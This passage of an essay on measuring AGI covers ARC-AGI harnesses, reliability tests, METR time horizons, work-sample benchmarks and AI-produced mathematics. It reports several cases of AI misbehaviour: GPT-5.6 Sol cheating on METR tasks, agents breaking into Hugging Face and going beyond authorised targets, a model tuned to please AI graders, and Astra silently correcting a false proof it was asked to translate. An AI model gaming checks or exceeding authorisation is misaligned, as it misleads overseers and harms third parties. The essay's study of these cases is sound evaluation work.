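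Chollet expressed this as a ratio. In simplified form, for one task that a system has learned to do to a set standard, it is:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

$GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the practice material does not provide. $P$ (priors) is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and $E$ (experience) is the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, and both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. The program that needed experience of 0.2 gets a ratio of $0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2$, while the one that needed 0.9 gets $0.6/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6$. The full formula averages such ratios over many tasks and many possible courses of training.

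Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. As a practical alternative, Chollet designed a test that keeps priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone who takes it.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The first version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one public puzzle, green cells form irregular loops on a black background, and the rule is to colour the black cells inside each closed loop yellow. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and then produce the output for a new grid, cell by cell. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple geometry,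 and the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle.

Most AI approaches scored below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5 percent, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether this score showed intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the test, and concluded that o3 was not AGI. The format gives some reason to suspect the test. Because the examples come with answers, a program can try thousands of candidate rules and keep one that reproduces every answer, without anything a person would call insight.

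In March 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with the same kind of grids. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (2025) reported that at the test's launch Claude 3.7 scored zero and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 percent. A public competition that year drew 1,455 teams, and the best scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's main development as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises a program for a single puzzle.

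Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games, with more than 1,000 levels in over 150 environments. It has no worked examples to check a guess against. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the system receives no instructions and has to work out the objective for itself. The system sees a grid, takes an action and sees what changes. In the game s5i5, for instance, some cells are controls that rotate a mechanism or change the length of its coloured parts, and the player has to discover both the controls and the arrangement that completes the level. This requires exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal and planning a route to it.

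The score also depends on how many actions the system needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. In a Hacker News discussion copied on qiksolve, Chollet explained that the formula gives less credit for brute force and more weight to harder levels than to introductory ones. He said it follows a robotics measure called SPL (success weighted by path length). Under SPL, a robot that travels 20 metres to reach a target 10 metres away gets half the credit, and a robot that never arrives gets none.

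ARC Prize says that humans score 100 percent, which could be mistaken for the average person's score. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize explained in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025) that the equivalent claim about version 2 meant that people had solved every task, but no one person had to solve them all. For version 3, OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent. One participant in the Hacker News discussion objected that a logic test on which the average person scores below half is not a test for AGI. At the least, a system that scores 100 percent has done much better than an ordinary player.

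### From under one percent to full marks

In its launch post, ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly. The figures below, and the date listed for each model, come from ARC Prize's results table.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
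|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
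| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Version 3 is saturated for the leading systems from three companies, though it still separates them from weaker ones. It also exposed a weakness that the earlier versions had missed. GPT-5.6 could hardly play the games, despite scoring nearly full marks on the first version and over 90 percent on the second.

The last column is easy to misread because the table does not give the harness used for each score, and the harness can affect a score more than the model does.

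### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, since the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. It reviewed the model's attempts and explained the score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

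OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model in a standard way, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

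When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost in $ thousands, standard | Cost in $ thousands, adapter |
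|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | **99.9%** | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. Keeping its earlier reasoning improved its score far more than increasing the amount of reasoning before each move.

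The standard score is the right one for comparing models because every model gets the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large rise in two months. The adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Any developer can use those features, so the higher score does not depend on a private laboratory set-up.

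A comparison with people is harder to settle. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter makes a model's situation more like that of the human testers, and ARC Prize used adapter runs to compare Astra's efficiency with human efficiency. The drawback is that outsiders cannot read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves.

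According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level with another harness, built by Nvidia. The research harness PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

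### Human efficiency, and why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

With the adapter and at its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In OpenAI's launch post, Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

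Astra's notes suggest that it was learning the games as it played. It invented a shorthand to record the position of each control, the length of each moving part, and which changes to make in which order. A model could hardly have memorised such details for games it had not seen.

But efficiency can also be measured by cost. People cost ARC Prize about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. If Astra's cheapest run had covered 150 games, it would have cost about $116 a game. The action count also leaves out most of Chollet's ratio. It measures the experience a system gains inside a game, but not what the system learned in training. The test addresses this by keeping most games hidden and requiring little prior knowledge. A developer could still build thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the action count would not show that some of the model's skill came from that training.

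ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at the launch that saturating version 3 would not prove a system had this ability. The games are short and closed, with fixed goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Few situations outside a game are like that. Each environment is also separate, so the test does not show whether a system can keep a new skill and build on it over months. After Astra's result, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

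That verdict is consistent with what ARC Prize said beforehand, but it also means no score in the series could establish AGI. Each version measures a remaining gap between people and machines, and the foundation plans to replace it once systems close that gap. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the field could declare AGI when ARC Prize runs out of gaps to test. The evidence for AGI would then be that nobody at the foundation could design a new test, which would depend on the designers' ingenuity as well as the machines' abilities.

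By March 2026, ARC Prize had begun work on a fourth version of its test and was planning a fifth, but in late November its results table still covered only three. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Five AI laboratories sponsored the development of version 3, so they helped pay for a test of their own products. As a safeguard, ARC Prize set up an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

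### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test that depends little on novelty. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. One prompt, which a child could answer, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test is meant to measure whether a model gets such questions right every time, even when the wording or the picture changes slightly.

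A model can answer a question correctly by luck, and asking again with slight variations makes it less likely that luck is mistaken for ability. Google's strict measure requires a model to succeed every time, not just once as a lenient measure would.

Most benchmarks report something nearer to the lenient figure, or an average. An average can look reassuring and still hide a good many failures. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly, and its errors are independent, its chances over $n$ attempts are:

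$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a tester puts four variants of one question to a model four times each, which makes 16 answers.

| Chance of a correct answer | All 16 correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | 99.998% |
| 90% | 19% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 99.5% | 92% | nearly 100% |

A model that answered every question by coin toss would look perfect on the lenient measure, while a model that was right 98 percent of the time would fail more than a quarter of the questions on the strict one.

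In practice errors are not independent. The same model sees the same picture each time, and if it cannot tell yellow from orange in that picture, it will probably be wrong again on the next attempt. Some questions are hard for it and most are not. Three imaginary models, each right 98 percent of the time over 100 questions, show how much this matters:

| Where the errors fall | All 16 correct | At least one of 16 correct |
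|---|---|---|
| spread evenly over all the questions | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 4 questions right half the time, the rest always right | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 2 questions always wrong, the rest always right | 98% | 98% |

The 72 percent figure is therefore a minimum. At the same average score, a model whose errors cluster on a few questions passes more questions on the strict measure than one whose errors are spread out.

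Whether errors cluster also affects how a user can deal with them. If a model is right 98 percent of the time and its mistakes are random, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy to 99.9 percent. If it always misreads the same picture, asking again repeats the mistake and may make the user more confident in it.

Failures of this kind also occur on practical tasks. According to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts in tests on real spreadsheets and reports. If errors were independent, that would mean about 91 percent accuracy per attempt.

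### What easy questions leave out

LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity's First Exam, un test per l'affidabilità degli LLM* (2026) notes that 544 prompts cannot represent everything people ask an assistant to do, and that Google both made the test and reported the results. Google opened a three-week competition to find new everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These questions are good for finding weaknesses, but models will fail on them more often than in ordinary use. Any that Google publishes can also contaminate the training data of later models. Google says frontier models had already made significant progress on the exam in six months.

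The announcement also gives no human scores. Nearly everyone could answer the neon-sign question once, but someone who had to answer hundreds of such questions several times each would surely make a few mistakes through boredom or misreading. Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a model scores lower than a person would, or by how much.

Finally, much everyday work lacks the exact description of the expected answer that comes with an elementary question. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in loops. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. These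 are users' impressions, not measurements, and an OpenAI employee attributed part of the gap between early reviews and public reactions to changes made shortly before release. Still, they concern understanding what a user wants, which neither test covers. The player of an ARC game must find the goal, but each game has only one, and it never depends on what somebody else had in mind.

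## Samples of paid work and the length of tasks

Researchers who think of AGI as the ability to do people's jobs test AI systems on tasks from real jobs under controlled conditions and compare the results with those of paid professionals. Employers do much the same when they give job applicants a trial task.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early researchers, wanted the field to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". In a 2005 article for AI Magazine, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he argued that machines with real human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considered the employment test even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university,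 takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper, so physical work counts. Nilsson required a machine only to do the job acceptably, while OpenAI's Charter requires it to do better than a person.

Nilsson argued for a single system with modest built-in abilities that people could teach to do any job, as they teach a new employee. He did not want to reach the goal with a thousand narrow programs, which could in principle do a thousand jobs without any of them being general.

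Testing an AI system on an entire job is impractical because a job consists of hundreds of duties and can last for years. Later researchers have therefore divided the work into tasks small enough to assign and grade.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it achieves a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

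METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

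Each model then attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, $p(t)$ is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which $p(t)$ is 80 percent, which is $h_{50}/4^{1/\beta}$.

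At its 50 percent horizon, a model may complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also excludes long tasks that are just many short tasks put together. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

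### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 percent horizon of "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its current tasks were long enough. The 80 percent horizon was about 3.1 hours, although the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

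Two points determine the curve. Horizons of 16 and 3.1 hours give a $\beta$ of $\ln 4 / \ln(16/3.1)$, or about 0.84, and horizons of 16 and 4 hours give exactly 1. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Human time for the task | Success if the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours | Success if it is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 29% |

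These figures are illustrative because 16 hours is a lower bound on the 50 percent horizon. If the true 50 percent horizon were 30 hours and the 80 percent horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, success on one-hour tasks would be 89 percent, almost unchanged, but success on forty-hour tasks would rise to 46 percent. The curve is therefore fairly reliable for tasks that take a few hours but unreliable for tasks that take a week.

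On the 3.1-hour curve, the model reaches 99 percent success only on tasks of about four minutes, so its 50 percent horizon is far longer than the tasks it can do dependably. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

In June 2026 METR gave three values for the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because the model cheated on some tasks, exploiting the test to get a passing mark without doing the work as intended. METR got the lowest value by counting cheating as failure, the highest by counting it as success, and the middle one by an intermediate treatment. It did not regard the figures as robust.

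The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as recent estimates suggest, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to a year and a half of progress. For someone who needs the work done, 11.3 hours is the most relevant value, because a program that passes its check without doing the task is useless. That value may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

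Most estimates for later models are extrapolations. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the old relation between index scores and horizons still holds at lengths for which METR had few tasks.

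METR responded by widening its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new capability evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, they include tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Some of the other capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

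### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is more robust than any single estimate in it. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new software, the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although that time may come from a few attempts and leaves out people who gave up. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied these assumptions and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent.

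Including failed human attempts did raise the horizons themselves, by 28 to 47 percent, because the people who fail are often those for whom the task would have taken longest. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. If METR gave the harder tasks to its better workers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could bias even the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

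Doubling the horizon does not always take the same improvement in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one with a small gain in ability, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, requires a much larger gain. Outside that range, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the objection applies more to the early part of METR's chart than to the recent part.

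The larger uncertainty is what a horizon on these tasks implies about other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, which METR does not claim. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in something else.

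Even within programming and research, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and have a clear criterion of success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam calculates from company data that AI agents reach 80 percent success only on internal tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports 46 percent success on internal research tasks of two to four hours. These times are not directly comparable with METR's, because an insider who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's outside contractors take.

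### Single deliverables and whole freelance projects

Two tests released within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 used samples from a much wider range of occupations, and produced very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025), the best model came close to the standard of experienced professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best system could do almost none of the projects.

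OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations that people do mainly on computers, such as lawyer, nurse manager and financial analyst, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks required products such as legal briefs, spreadsheets or slide decks, and took experts about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the expert's without knowing which was which.

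The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animated videos, architectural plans, 3D models and computer games. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630, though half took less than 11.5 hours. Each AI system tested received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

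| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Graders | professionals in the same occupation, without knowing who made what | evaluators with the freelancer's version for reference |
| To succeed, the AI's work must be | at least as good as the expert's | acceptable to a reasonable client |
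| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (the agent Manus) |

The two percentages are on different scales. If two equally good accountants competed on GDPval, each would win about half the comparisons, leaving ties aside, even if every client would accept the work of both. About 50 percent on GDPval therefore means parity with the experts. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers' work is the standard for success, so parity would be close to 100 percent. Opus 4.1's 47.6 percent was a strong result, while Manus's 2.5 percent amounts to six projects out of 240.

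Task length explains only part of the remaining gap. If success falls with length as steeply as it does for Claude Mythos Preview, going from a 7-hour to a 29-hour task reduces the success rate by a factor of 3.3 at most, however weak the model, but the two scores differ by a factor of 19. The kind of work probably mattered more. Language models of 2025 could write a report well, but they could barely check a video or a 3D model for errors. Many submissions to the Remote Labor Index contained damaged files, lacked required parts or looked amateurish. A project missing one essential part is also worth little to a client, while a memo with a weak paragraph may still beat an expert's.

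Grading GDPval also takes more judgement than grading the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for the Index's evaluators. This is unsurprising, since it is easier to agree that a video is unusable than to choose between two competent briefs. A win rate also does not measure how bad the losing work was. A model could beat the expert on 80 tasks in 100 and make a dangerous mistake on one of the others.

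GDPval scores rose quickly after the first results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of comparisons in December 2025 and that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83 percent the following March. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, OpenAI's charts used a second version of the test, which Mowshowitz lists as internal, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The 2.5 percent figure on the Remote Labor Index is for 2025 systems and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Still, the two tests together show that a system can match experts on well-defined office documents while failing at nearly all of a broad sample of freelance projects.

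### Partial credit in computer use

Giving partial credit on long tasks can change a score as much as changing the model. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI agent can complete computer tasks using ordinary software. One reported score, 20.6 percent, counts only tasks completed in full. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls the world's best computer-use model, scored 72.6 percent with partial credit. Because the two scores come from different models and were calculated differently, the difference between them does not measure progress.

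If every task had ten parts, and a model got each part right 85.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would score 85.4 percent with partial credit and $0.854^{10}$, or 20.6 percent, for complete tasks. A model with the lower of the two published scores could therefore be better than Astra. In practice errors cluster, as they do on elementary questions, which brings the two kinds of score closer together.

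Partial credit is the more useful score when a person will check the agent's work and complete what is missing, because that person benefits from every correct part. The score for complete tasks is more useful when someone wants to hand over the task entirely, which is the relevant case for definitions of AGI that require autonomy, such as OpenAI's. Partial credit is also better for tracking improvement in weak systems, since a model that improves from two correct parts in ten to eight may still complete no tasks.

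### Goals, colleagues and responsibility

In a work sample, somebody has already decided what needs doing. A GDPval task comes with detailed instructions and the necessary files, whereas an office worker may spend a morning asking questions to find out what a manager wants. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened the instructions and left out some of the context. A professional might do worse too, but could normally ask for the missing information.

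Few of these tests let the worker consult other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require discussion with the client, and METR cites the need to deal with other people as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. A project manager may spend almost the whole day persuading people, reminding them and settling disagreements. This work produces few documents that a grader could compare, so it is hard to include in a sample.

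Responsibility is another part of the job that a deliverable does not show. An accountant who cannot reconcile the books is expected to report the problem, and gets into trouble for inventing a figure. Most work samples give no credit for saying that a task cannot be done, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how a model may behave under such a rule. OpenAI has since tested the behaviour directly, using a test it built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures cover one kind of misconduct, and Mowshowitz still found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would mark highly, whether or not it matched what the user intended.

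Work samples also do not measure learning on the job, although Nilsson made the capacity to be taught central to his proposal. To measure it, testers would have to leave a system in one job for months and see whether it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer instructions over time. In METR's tasks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a system starts each assignment afresh, so the ability to learn from earlier assignments would not raise its score.

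## Open research problems solved with AI

An open research problem has no known solution, so a system that solves one cannot have copied the answer from its training data, though it may have found many of the ideas there. Graders also have no reference answer to compare it with, as they do for a work sample, where a professional has already done the same task. Mathematics suits this kind of test better than other fields because a complete proof settles the question and a computer can check every step.

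### Research problems with known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, falls between a math contest and a set of open problems. Mathematicians write new problems for it, each with a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. When Tier 4, the hardest level, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

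The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The early scores may have been a little too low, because a correct answer would have been marked wrong if the answer key was wrong. But wrong keys cannot explain most of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the old Tier 4 keys had been wrong, a system as good as Astra would have scored above 50 percent on the original set.

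A solver working on a Tier 4 problem knows that somebody has already found the answer, while a researcher working on an open problem has no such assurance. Tier 4 problems are also graded on the answer alone, so a model can get credit by spotting a pattern in small cases without being able to prove that the pattern continues.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Epoch AI chose 68 that were still open and gave AI systems a fixed budget to attempt them. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI reported that a pre-release version of Astra solved two, or 3 percent.

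The gap between 97.6 and 3 percent is partly due to how the problems were selected. People who write benchmark problems have to be able to solve them, while nobody who has tried an open problem has solved it. Some of the 68 may need methods nobody has invented yet. Most mathematicians who spent a week on the same list would probably solve none, so 3 percent is also not a poor result by human standards.

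The Erdős set has an advantage over news of famous conjectures because it includes failures. When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders seldom learn how many other problems the model attempted or how much computation those attempts used. The announcement shows that a system can solve such a problem given enough resources, but not how often it would.

### Navier–Stokes

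The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can blow up. If the proof is correct, the equations can in a sense "break", as the magazine Plus put it, because infinite values have no physical meaning.

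In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, Port writes that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent. Port gives an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A few mathematicians coordinated the process but did not shape the argument.

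People were already far along on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. A dispute over credit followed, and OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. The dispute matters for measuring ability as well as for fairness, because a system that starts from other people's nearly finished ideas has done less than one that starts from the question.

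OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean has not checked OpenAI's paper. In one example, they asked Astra to translate into Lean a false proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but Astra returned code that used the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is valid, but the argument Astra was asked to translate is still wrong.

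Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. At one step, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and its proof is different. They think the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they say its written argument needs the same peer review as any other.

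They also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That limit matters less to readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true, because they can skip the written argument and read the formal statement, which is usually short.

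Mathematicians quoted in November thought OpenAI's proof looked correct but had not fully checked it, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own solution, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Terence Tao called their write-up readable but incomplete.

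### The October manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) covers 722 manuscripts. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes counts 377. According to the summary of Kakaes's report in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), most of those 377 came from a single prompt. If so, they are better evidence of what a model can do unaided than any result that took months of expert guidance.

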